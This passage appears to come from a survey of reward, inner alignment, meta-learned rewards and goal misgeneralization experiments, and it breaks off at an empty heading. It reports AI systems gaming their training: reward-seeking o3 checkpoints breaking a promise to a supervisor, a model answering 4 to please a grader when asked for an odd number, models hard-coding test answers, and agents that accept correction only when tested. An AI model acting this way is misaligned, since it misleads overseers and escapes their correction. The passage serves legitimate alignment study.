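Alex Turner takes the argument further in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He makes two claims: that trained agents will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake, and that reward is not best understood as a kind of utility function at all. The second is easiest to see in the policy-gradient update, the rule behind many reinforcement-learning methods:

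$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x_t)\; R(\tau)\right]$$

*J* is the policy's expected total reward, and τ is one attempt at a task, in which the agent takes action $a_t$ in situation $x_t$. The term with the logarithm is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely. This term is multiplied by *R*(τ), the total reward for the attempt.

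Suppose an agent has a single weight, and the logistic function of that weight gives the probability that the agent turns left. The weight starts at 0, so the agent is equally likely to turn left or right. It happens to turn left. With a learning rate of 0.1, a reward of 1 raises the probability of turning left from 50% to about 51%, a reward of 10 raises it to about 62%, and a reward of 0 leaves it at 50%. The reward determines how much the weight changes, but nothing in the calculation gives the agent a thought about reward.

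However, the left-hand side of the equation is the direction in which expected reward rises fastest, so reward is a target of the training algorithm even if the trained policy has some other target or none. Part of the dispute over what "the RL agent" optimizes arises because the phrase can refer to the training algorithm or the trained policy.

### Turner's argument about motivation

Turner's first claim is a prediction about what training produces. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. When the reward arrives, the robot's network is processing information about trash, cans and arm movements, so the update strengthens those computations. It could strengthen the thought "this will get me reward" only if the robot were already having that thought. Turner asks why, if the training room has blue walls, we should expect the robot to think about reward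 any more than about the wall being blue.

Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but it selects equally for whatever reliably accompanies reward, such as putting trash away. Selecting for something does not guarantee a system that wants it. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, for example, but humans generally don't aim to maximize it.

If the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button, it can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and put less trash away. Since it cares about putting trash away, it leaves the button alone, much as a person might refuse a drug they expected to become addicted to.

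Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward. These proofs would count against Turner's view if real agents met their conditions, but he thinks none do. One condition is that the agent tries every action at least once, and a real agent that did so would soon kill itself. If the proofs applied to people, anyone would eventually cross the world to get a sufficiently rewarding drug.

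Turner allows that agents may develop weaker, secondary desires for reward. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning to predict the environment. This excludes systems such as the board-game program AlphaZero, which plan ahead using an explicit measure of success. It seems natural to call reward the target of those systems.

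If Turner is right, designers should choose rewards based on the habits of thought they reinforce, instead of looking for a reward that would be safe to maximize. Mikulik had suggested something similar under the name "end-to-end alignment," which means fitting the learned goal to what people want without requiring it to match the reward as an intermediate step. On this view, the best reward for training an agent could be one that nobody would want the agent to pursue.

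### Whether systems pursue reward anyway

A simple training rule can produce a sophisticated learner. A reply in the discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* describes an agent trained by REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, that repeats a choice until it has failed five times and then switches. The agent might have learned a fixed rule, or its weights might implement a Bayesian model of the environment in which five failures are enough evidence that the environment has changed.

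Such a model could lead the agent to switch levers after five failures. Suppose that one lever pays half the time, the other never pays, and somebody occasionally swaps them. Each failure doubles the odds that a swap has happened. If the odds start at 1 to 20, four failures bring them to 16 to 20 and a fifth to 32 to 20, so the agent changes levers. The training rule contains no model of levers and no plan, but it has produced an algorithm that predicts payouts and acts to get them. The reply argues that reward *is* the target of that inner algorithm. The behaviour alone doesn't show which algorithm the agent has, so the example shows that an agent could learn this one, but not how often that happens.

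Turner's argument assumed that a system early in reinforcement learning wouldn't know about reward. But a language model has already read about reward by then, so reinforcement learning may strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models may also have learned the stereotype that clever AIs chase reward. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. Before concluding otherwise, he would need to see, among other conditions, a system choose a higher reward signal over a completed task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and do so by trying to influence the signal itself.

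By that standard the evidence mostly favours Turner. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged Claude towards rewriting its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Developers far more often see a model write the expected test answers into its code. Turner considers this an unintended way of doing the task, not evidence that the model wants the reward signal.

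One critic agrees that current models are not pure reward optimizers but finds the distinction less comforting. The critic argues that models such as o3 seem to have the goal of being credited with solving the task, and will pursue it in strange ways that training never specifically rewarded. That goal is closer to the reward than to what the developers intended. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the related argument that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also take seriously several similar motivations, which carry different risks.

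In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested checkpoints of o3, taken before any safety training, in a situation where finishing a coding task meant breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after training on invented documents implying that graders reward finishing the task, and 9% of the time after training on invented documents implying that graders reward honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

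So the model's beliefs about its grader affected whether it kept its word, and the effect was much larger late in training. But the experiment doesn't meet Turner's test, because pleasing the grader and finishing the task required the same action, and the model didn't try to alter the signal. One transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an illustration comes closer. A user asked for an odd number, stray data in the prompt suggested that a grader wanted an even one, and the model answered 4.

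These cases also show that the translation through world states is ambiguous. The maze reward could become "the agent has reached a door" or "the computer has recorded a 1". The two descriptions agree throughout training as long as nothing interferes with the computer. An agent that pursued the recorded number would match the base objective in the most literal sense. Turner remarks that an algorithm that reliably produced such agents would "solve" inner alignment in that sense, but hardly anyone who worries about inner alignment would be satisfied with it.

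### Goals inside the network or behaviour outside it

People use the term "inner alignment" for two different claims. The objective-focused reading, which follows the 2019 definition, concerns an explicit goal that the network represents and uses in a search. The generalization-focused reading concerns what the system does in situations unlike its training, and under it goals matter only insofar as they help predict that behavior.

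The readings also differ in what they require of the base objective. On the first, a base objective is outer aligned if a system that optimized it perfectly, with unlimited data, would be trying to do what people want. On the second, it only has to produce the right behaviour on the training distribution, and behaviour elsewhere is a matter of generalization. One point in favour of the second reading is that, as *refactoring alignment attempt 2* notes, only the loss function's values on the training distribution can influence the trained model. To shape how the model generalizes, designers therefore have to rely on better data and the tendencies of the training method, or find another source of information, such as tools that act on the goal inside the network.

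According to *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, the objective-focused reading depends on the assumption that correcting the mesa-objective will also correct the behaviour. Hubinger finds this assumption reasonable because he thinks the worst failures would be intentional, with a system competently pursuing a bad goal.

Knowing a system's mesa-objective can be insufficient to predict its behaviour, because the objective affects behaviour only through the system's beliefs. An agent that plans by simulating the outcomes of its actions and choosing the plan with the highest predicted reward has an explicit goal, but its simulation may be badly wrong in unfamiliar surroundings. For example, a door-seeking agent that has never met a mirror may keep walking into reflections of doors in a maze full of mirrors. Somebody who knew only its mesa-objective would predict that it reaches the door. An agent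 that does no internal search, such as one that acts on learned estimates of the score, may still behave as though it wanted points in new levels of a game, provided the estimates remain accurate there.

A defender of the objective-focused reading can answer that it at least helps predict where the agent will fail. If we know that the agent simulates outcomes and scores them, we know that it will fail where its simulation is wrong. A summary of past behaviour, such as "it goes to doors", doesn't explain why the pattern held, so it is little help in predicting when the pattern will stop.

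Under the behavioural approach, somebody still has to decide which of an agent's actions were mistakes. If none count as mistakes, the agent can never fail at its goal, and even walking into a mirror counts as something it wanted to do. In practice, researchers on both sides need to distinguish a system that becomes incompetent in a new situation from one that stays competent but pursues the wrong goal, because the second can do far more damage.

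### What a generalization guarantee covers

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, offer a framework that has no place for a learned goal. They replace the single training objective with a large collection of requirements, each made up of a loss function ℓ, a distribution of examples $\mathcal{D}$ and a threshold τ for how much loss is acceptable. Write $\bar{\ell}(f)$ for the average loss of a system *f* on those examples. The aim is to make

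$$\Pr_{\mathcal{T}}\left(\bar{\ell}(f) > \tau\right)$$

as small as possible, where $\mathcal{T}$ is a distribution over requirements. This is the probability that the system fails a requirement drawn at random.

The main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. Suppose model A's loss is 0.01 lower than model B's on ordinary roads but 5 higher in emergencies, which make up one moment in a thousand. A's average loss is still about 0.005 lower, so training selects A, the more dangerous model. If lane-keeping and avoiding pedestrians were separate requirements, better lane-keeping could not make up for hitting a pedestrian.

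Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a "mis-alignment gap" as the difference between how badly a system violates requirements in general and how badly it violates the ones it trained on. Both terms measure the whole system, so one can be subtracted directly from the other. The definition avoids the type problem because it doesn't include the mesa-objective.

The theorems are narrower than the paper's title suggests. Several of them concern testing a finished system on fresh requirements. For example, with losses between 0 and 1, a system might be tested on 35 new examples of each of 120 randomly drawn requirements. If its true average loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 5% of all requirements, it has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. Estimating the gap itself takes more data. Halving the error requires about four times as many requirements, and the paper shows that no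 method can avoid this in the worst case.

Another theorem covers a method that trains a series of models, giving more weight each time to the requirements that earlier models violated, and then picks one of the models at random for each action. With high probability, this satisfies every training requirement on average over the random choice. The proof assumes that a single system could satisfy all the requirements by some margin, and that each round of training comes close to the best possible result. It does not establish that success carries over to requirements the learner never saw, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua name as the principal open question. They provide a way to check for generalization, but no general account of when to expect it.

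Every guarantee is also relative to $\mathcal{T}$. If all the requirements describe mazes with red doors, the red-seeker will pass the 120 tests as easily as the door-seeker. Adding more kinds of maze would expose the red-seeker, but more variety may not expose a model that has learned to predict what its grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model can score as well as an aligned one however varied the training, because it does whatever it predicts the grader will reward for each requirement.

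## Objectives that produce objectives: designed rewards and meta-learning

Programmers usually write a training objective by hand, but they can also use a search process to find one. An outer loop proposes a reward or a learning rule, and an inner loop trains an agent with it. The outer loop then scores the result by its own criterion, the meta-objective, and revises the proposal. The agent may also acquire its own goals during training, which can differ from both the reward and the meta-objective.

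One reason to add the extra loop is that using the meta-objective directly as the reward often works badly.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, take an agent *A* that learns from reward, a set $R_A$ of reward functions that it could learn from, and a distribution $\mathcal{E}$ of environments. If the agent lives in environment *E* with reward function *r*, the result is a history *h* of everything that happens in its lifetime. A fitness function *F* gives each history a score. The optimal reward is the one whose agents get the highest average fitness:

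$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in R_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{E \sim \mathcal{E}}\left[F\big(h(A, r, E)\big)\right]$$

The meta-objective *F* scores the agent's whole lifetime, including the mistakes it makes while learning. One reward can therefore be better than another just because the agent learns faster from it. The agent *A* also appears in the formula, so the best reward for one kind of learner may be a poor one for another.

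Suppose that an agent chooses ten times between eating and idling, and weighs only immediate reward. Offspring come later, and only if the agent has eaten at least eight meals. If the reward is for fitness itself, meaning offspring, neither choice brings immediate reward, so the agent chooses at random. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of choices, 45 contain eight meals, 10 contain nine and 1 contains ten, so the agent produces offspring in 56 cases, or 5.5%. Rewarding eating works better even when the goal is offspring, because the agent then eats every time and always produces them.

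The reward for eating makes up for the learner's limited foresight. A far-sighted agent wouldn't need it, because it could foresee that eating would lead to offspring and eat for that reason. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, describes earlier results as showing that an agent with limited computation can do better by its designer's measure with a built-in reward that differs from that measure.

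Whether a reward for eating leads to offspring also depends on which foods are in the environment. Suppose the agent now chooses between a nutritious food and a sweet one with no nutritional value, and both bring the same reward. The agent never skips a meal, but it picks between the foods at random, so its chance of getting eight nutritious meals falls back to 5.5%. If the sweet food brings slightly more reward, the agent eats nothing else and never has offspring. In both cases, the learner and the reward function are the same as before.

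### Rewards for water and for opening boxes

Singh and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated 6×6 grid divided by walls into four rooms. In their first experiment, food is always available in one corner and water in another, and the two corners vary from one environment to the next. An agent that eats is not hungry for one time step, which adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink, thirst returns with 10% probability at each step.

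The agents used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table estimating how much future reward each action will lead to. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Many of them led to higher fitness over a lifetime of 75,000 steps than any reward that depended only on whether the agent was hungry. The best one was:

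| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore loses an extra 0.04 for also being thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely hunger-based one had a thirst penalty of this kind, and fitness was highest when the penalty was 0.04. With larger penalties, some agents spent far more time not thirsty but ate too little. In theory, Q-learning would eventually learn to use water under a hunger-based reward too, so the penalty probably helps by getting the agent to the water sooner.

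The bottom row seems to favour being fed and thirsty over being fed and not thirsty, which would mislead anyone who read the reward function as a list of what is good for the agent. Singh and colleagues ignored this row when they analysed the thirst penalty because agents are so rarely fed.

The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it in the step right after opening the box. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so no behaviour could raise fitness until then. The best of 54,000 reward functions still penalised a hungry agent less for a half-open box (−0.01) than for a closed one (−0.05). Agents with this reward learned to open boxes during the first half of their lives, so they could eat as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best purely hunger-based reward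 still had to learn that boxes were worth opening. Singh and colleagues compare the early box-opening to play and curiosity, which psychologists call intrinsically motivated because animals do them for their own sake.

In these experiments, the outer loop builds into the reward function what holds in every environment, such as the usefulness of water, while the inner loop records in the agent's table what differs between environments, such as which corner the water is in. An agent that learned in a grid with water in the north-east corner acts as though it values that corner, although neither the fitness function nor the reward function refers to corners.

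Singh and colleagues found these rewards by exhaustively searching a small set whose form they had chosen in advance. They showed that the best reward can look quite unlike fitness, but the grids are very simple and the method wouldn't scale to a large space of rewards.

### Goals that evolve

Those experiments use an explicit fitness function. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, earlier asked whether agents could learn with only natural selection as feedback. Their simulated world contains plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent has an action network, which chooses its moves, and an evaluation network, which converts what the agent senses into a single number rating its situation.

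An agent inherits the weights of both networks, with mutations. Its evaluation network stays the same for life, while its action network learns. If the evaluation goes up after a move, learning makes that move more likely in similar situations, and if the evaluation goes down, learning makes it less likely. The evaluation network supplies the base objective for the action network. The closest thing to a meta-objective is the survival and reproduction of the agents that carry the evaluation network, since agents with bad evaluations tend to learn bad habits and die before reproducing. The program doesn't calculate a fitness score for the evaluation network.

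Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution survived better than populations with either alone. They published no code, learning rates or statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the experiment and ran 4,000 trials of each design, each lasting at most 2,000 steps. They also tried agents that used short lists of soft if-then rules instead of neural networks. The table gives the average number of steps before a population died out or the trial ended.

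| | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Neither (fixed random weights) | 905 | not tested |

The original ordering held, but inherited goals contributed less than one might expect. Among the neural agents, those that evolved and learned lasted only about 60 steps longer than those that only learned, even though selection had not tuned the learning-only agents' evaluations. Agents that evolved without learning did worse than agents with fixed random weights, and worse than agents that wandered at random, which lasted 864 steps. Switching from networks to rule lists made more difference than adding evolution to learning. Hardware limits kept the trials short, so selection may have had too little time.

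Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, explain why an agent can't learn all of its evaluations. Something has to guide the agent in learning what to count as good, and if that guide is also learned, it needs a guide of its own. To avoid an infinite regress, at least one evaluation must be innate, supplied by some process other than the agent's own learning.

They also point out that Ackley and Littman had made the problem fairly easy, because their evaluation networks received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these quantities determined which agents died and which reproduced. Batali and Grundy gave their agents a much less informative input, the number of the current world state as four binary digits. In one of their worlds, states with exactly two 1s raised fitness and states with three or four lowered it, and agents had to evolve an evaluation that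 reflected this.

Some populations managed it. Their evaluations were fairly accurate but systematically distorted, and the distortions often improved the agents' behaviour, for example by making important features of the world easier to learn. As Singh and colleagues also found later with their thirst penalty, an evaluation that is wrong about fitness in certain ways can guide learning better than an accurate one.

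Other errors are not helpful. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), in *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, simulated agents that could decide when to reproduce. When the reward was based on energy, which seems a sensible stand-in for survival, the agents lost interest in mating, so learning worked against evolution. Adding a separate reward for every mating fixed the problem.

### Learning the learning rule

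An outer loop can also leave the reward as it is and change how the agent learns from it. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) reports a large-scale example from Google DeepMind. A reinforcement-learning algorithm normally specifies what the agent should predict, such as how much reward an action will lead to, and how those predictions should change its behaviour. Human experts work out both by trial and error. The researchers instead used a learned loss, which a "meta-network" computes from the agent's predictions and rewards. They also gave the agent extra outputs with no assigned meaning, so that the outer loop could determine their use.

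The meta-network begins with random weights, so at first the learning rule is arbitrary. A large population of agents then trains with it, each in its own environment. The outer loop estimates how well the agents perform and calculates a "meta-gradient", the direction in which to adjust the meta-network so that agents trained with it would perform better. After many rounds, the finished rule can train new agents in environments that were not used to discover it.

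Oh and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, on a standard set of 57 Atari games, and tested it on two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training environments to discover a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on the games Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that their rules beat or were competitive with the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks. The rules improved when more environments were used in discovery, and also worked for agents with many more parameters than those used in discovery.

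The outputs without assigned meaning predicted upcoming events, such as large rewards, and how random the agent's choices would soon be. This extends a 2020 result by Oh and colleagues, who discovered a rule on toy environments that still worked on Atari games. That rule used a learned alternative to the usual predictions of future reward.

The meta-objective and the environment's reward do not conflict here, because the outer loop measures performance in the same games whose reward the agents receive. But the agents train on a loss that no programmer wrote. A researcher has to interpret the meta-network to find out what a Disco103 agent trains to do, whereas the winning reward in the water experiment can be read from a table of four numbers.

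### Learning that happens inside a network

Programmers built the inner loop in all these systems, but training can also produce one. In recurrent meta-reinforcement learning, for example, a trained network adapts to a new task with its weights frozen.

For this to work, the network needs the results of its actions as input. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* describes a typical design, in which an agent uncovers tiles on a 7×7 board. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each red tile, −1 for each blue one, 10 for the last red one and −2 for choosing a tile it has already uncovered. At every step, the recurrent part of the network receives the board, the agent's previous action and the reward that followed.

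A simpler task shows why training would then favour learning within the task. Suppose an agent can pull either of two levers, ten times per episode. One lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but which lever gives 1 is random in each episode. An agent with no memory averages 5 per episode. An agent that repeats a lever after a 1 and switches after a 0 can miss the reward only on the first pull, so it averages 9.5. Training on total reward therefore favours weights that make the network behave like the second agent.

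This weakens the argument that a policy cannot pursue reward because it has no access to reward. A recurrent agent of this kind takes reward as an input and changes its behaviour in response. If it received a reward of 1 after every pull of the losing lever, it would keep pulling that lever. But its rule has only two parts and does not compare options, so the agent learns without being an optimizer in the 2019 sense.

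Hubinger and colleagues discuss two early papers that made stronger claims. In "Learning to Reinforcement Learn", Wang and colleagues argued that their network must contain its own learning procedure because it could solve extremely varied environments without retraining. Duan and colleagues made a similar claim for a system called RL². But the lever agent shows that adapting to new tasks does not prove that a network searches by an explicit criterion.

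### Gradient descent in context

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald and colleagues hypothesized that training on this task leads the network to fit a small model to the sequence it is reading, by gradient descent, and to use that model for its prediction. The network's weights stay the same while it reads, and the small model's parameters exist only in the network's temporary activity.

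For example, suppose that each number in a sequence is some multiple *w* of the one before, and that the network has seen 1, 2, 4. It could estimate *w* by reducing the squared error on the steps it has already seen:

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(2 - w)^2 + (4 - 2w)^2\right]$$

The gradient is 5*w* − 10. If the network starts with *w* = 0 and moves against the gradient with a step size of 0.1, *w* becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. Its predictions for the next number are 4, 6 and 7, approaching the right answer, 8. The same procedure applied to 1, 3, 9 would lead to 27, because the data determine *w*.

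This example has two losses. The base objective is the error on the next item, averaged over all training sequences, and it determines the network's weights. The in-context loss *L* is the error on earlier items in a single sequence, and it determines *w*. Von Oswald and colleagues call the inner process mesa-optimization, after Hubinger and colleagues, because nobody built it into the transformer. They showed that simplified "linear" transformers can, in theory, reduce squared-error losses like *L* in context.

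*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) examines whether training actually produces such a procedure in a single-layer linear transformer, trained on sequences in which each item depends on the one before in a simple way. The paper proves that training produces a network that performs gradient descent in context if the data meet a certain condition. If they don't, the trained network does not in general perform ordinary gradient descent. Even when the procedure emerges, it recovers the true pattern only under a further condition. The proof does not cover larger networks, so how much of a modern language model's ability to learn from its prompt works this way remains open.

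### Whether the in-context loss is a goal

If a network does run this procedure, it seems to qualify as a mesa-optimizer, because it searches for a value of *w* that makes *L* small. *L* is then its mesa-objective. Gradient descent never has to calculate *L*, only the direction that lowers it, so the network may not represent the objective explicitly. But that is not a good reason to exclude the network, because it would also exclude the training algorithms that Hubinger and colleagues use as their standard example of an optimizer.

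The more important difference is that the network searches over descriptions of the sequence, not actions. Although the network reduces *L*, nothing in *L* would lead it to make the text more regular, and so easier to predict, even if it could influence what came next. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, an agent that searches a tree of possible futures to decide how to act. Its designers built the search in, but if training produced a similar search in an ordinary network, the criterion for choosing between futures would be much closer to a goal in the everyday sense.

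The in-context loss can still differ from the base objective. Suppose a sequence doubles for ten steps and then starts to halve. The base objective rewards a correct prediction of the next number, but *L* counts every earlier step, so the network continues to predict growth for a while. This mismatch makes the network's predictions worse without making it competent at something else, as the red-seeking maze agent was. So in-context gradient descent is good evidence that training can produce an inner optimizer nobody asked for, but weak evidence that it produces the kind of goals that worry safety researchers.

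### Errors across two gaps

A reward can differ from the meta-objective, and an agent can learn an objective that differs from the reward. When people write the reward themselves, the first gap is the familiar one between the reward and what they intend.

Suppose we could express the meta-objective, the reward and the learned objective as scores for the same set of plans. If the reward is always within *a* of the meta-objective, and the learned objective is always within *b* of the reward, then the learned objective is always within *a* + *b* of the meta-objective. An agent that picks the best plan by its learned objective might overrate that plan by up to *a* + *b* and underrate the best plan by the meta-objective by the same amount, so it loses at most 2(*a* + *b*) on the meta-objective. If *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.03, the loss is at most 0.16.

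This guarantee requires a limit on the error for every plan, and a small average error isn't enough. If the meta-objective scores 1,000 plans from 0 to 1, the agent's own score might match it on 999 plans but be 1.01 for a plan worth 0. The average error would be only about 0.001, but the agent would pick the worthless plan. Either gap can cause a plan to be overrated like this, and an agent that searches more widely is more likely to find such a plan.

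Two errors can also cancel. Suppose the agent rewarded for eating learned where nutritious food always came in red bowls, and came to value red bowls. If someone then introduces the sweet food in blue bowls, the reward no longer tracks nutrition and the agent's goal no longer tracks the reward, but the agent still eats well because it chooses the red bowls. If the foods swap bowls, the agent eats the sweet food and has no offspring.

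An outer loop can take advantage of such cancellation because it scores the trained agents rather than the reward itself. The thirst penalty departed from fitness in a way that made up for slow learning, and a designer who checked only whether the reward matched fitness would have rejected it. But the outer loop can correct only for errors that affect its scores, so it would miss a taste for red bowls unless it tested agents with the bowls swapped.

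The same limit applies to a reward meant to make an AI accept correction from its programmers. Hubinger and colleagues note that a system trained on such a reward might have a mesa-objective that doesn't lead it to accept correction, even if a system that optimized the reward directly would. An outer loop could search for rewards that produce agents that accept correction, but an agent that accepts it only during testing would get the same score.

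## What experiments show about learned goals

If two goals earn the same reward in training, an agent's training score can't show which one it learned. Researchers can find out more by testing the agent in situations where the two goals call for different behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first such demonstrations with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning.

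### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues then put it in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

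The coin did have some effect on the trained agents. They missed it less often than an agent would if it couldn't see coins and only ran into them by chance.

Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent still acts competently. They propose a formal test that compares two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent is trying to reach some goal, or that it is following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, one policy walked steadily to the square where the goal used to be, and the test gave a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was 7% for another policy, which had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds, so for the video games they instead proposed a goal that fitted each agent's behaviour.

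For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues considered two candidate proxies, "move right" and "go to the wall". The agent has two parts. A "critic" estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, and an "actor" chooses the moves, using the critic's estimates only as feedback during training. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. An actor with the same preference would stop at the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. So the two parts, trained together on the same reward, had learned different proxies for getting the coin.

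This makes it hard to say what the agent's goal was. The critic's estimates look more like an objective represented inside the system, but the actor determines the behaviour. "Move right" is a behavioural objective, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

Their other agents learned different proxies:

- A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
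- An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

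Like Hubinger and colleagues, Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour simple proxies. They add that a proxy may also be easier to learn if it comes up more often than the intended goal. For example, keys are easier to get than opened chests. But they leave open which proxies an agent is most likely to learn, and so which kinds of variety in training would prevent it from learning a proxy instead of the intended goal.

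In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents far more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with a different kind of variety, and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to seek coins anywhere. The mouse needed more variety. It kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear anywhere in a fairly large region around that corner.

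### Finding the levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that how much variety is enough depends on the environment. They studied minimax-regret training, in which an adversary picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. They built three grid worlds modelled on these games and varied the share of training levels in which the proxy and the intended goal called for different behaviour, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They then tested every agent on such levels.

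Standard training, which draws levels from a fixed mix, failed in two of the worlds until about 10% of levels distinguished the proxy from the intended goal. In the third, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough. Training for much longer helped only slightly.

The regret-based methods store levels on which the agent seems to be doing badly and train on them repeatedly. When the cheese was usually in a corner, all of these methods produced cheese-seeking agents if 1% of levels distinguished the goals, and some did so with a smaller share of such levels. The most capable version also made random edits to stored levels and had access to the best possible score for each one. It stayed robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried.

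Outside a toy world, researchers usually can't calculate the best possible score. The more realistic versions estimate it from the agent's best score so far on a level, which can be far too low. Suppose an agent could open three chests in some level but has never opened more than one, because it spends its time collecting keys. Its best and current scores are both 1, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 2. The adversary then drops the level that the agent most needs to practise. In the world of keys and chests, standard training did better than the level-editing method with estimated regret.

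The adversary also has to find a revealing level before it can use one. If the original mix contains none, replaying levels cannot help, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that editing levels can, if the edits can move the cheese away from the corner or make a similar change. Minimax-regret training is therefore a promising remedy when revealing levels are rare in the original mix, but a much weaker one when they are absent.

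### Preferences that nobody trained

Experiments in CoinRun showed that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but nobody had predicted that the agent would learn to move right. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict what an agent will pursue from its training history alone.

Brown and Young's agents move through 8×8 mazes, seen as pixel images. In each training stage, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. Three colours and four shapes give 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of each agent on each of the 8 red and black goals. This gave 12 one-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents, or 108 in all. For a later analysis they added 190 agents whose mazes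 could contain a second object that earned nothing, for a total of 298.

Brown and Young then tested every agent with pairs of objects, including objects in a new colour and two new shapes. The 24 objects form 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. They recorded which object the agent reached first, if any.

Agents that had only ever had one goal at a time might have chosen erratically between two unfamiliar objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. To measure this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

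$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function. If three objects score 2, 1 and 0, for example, the agent should choose the first over the second 73% of the time, the second over the third 73% of the time, and the first over the third 88% of the time. An agent that preferred the third to the first would not fit any set of scores. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Across all 298 agents, the scores picked the right favourite in 89.73% of cases, leaving out near-ties.

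The scores describe the agents' behavioural objective unusually precisely, but they do not show that the agents contain a ranking of objects that they consult. A network that simply picked whatever resembled its training goal would also make consistent choices.

Among the 108 agents, shape generally counted for more than colour. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of any feature. However, an agent trained on red diamonds preferred red things to diamonds, and the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines also favoured colour. Which feature an agent prefers seems to depend on how easily its network can pick out that feature in the images it sees.

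Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second. An agent that learned to seek blue diamonds and was then trained on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage.

If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and valued the new feature much less than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent that had already learned to seek a red object of another shape and was then trained on red crosses mostly came to value red more. An agent trained only on red crosses valued crosses far more. Swapping the order of two goals with a shared feature could therefore change the outcome considerably. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

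### Latent policy gradients

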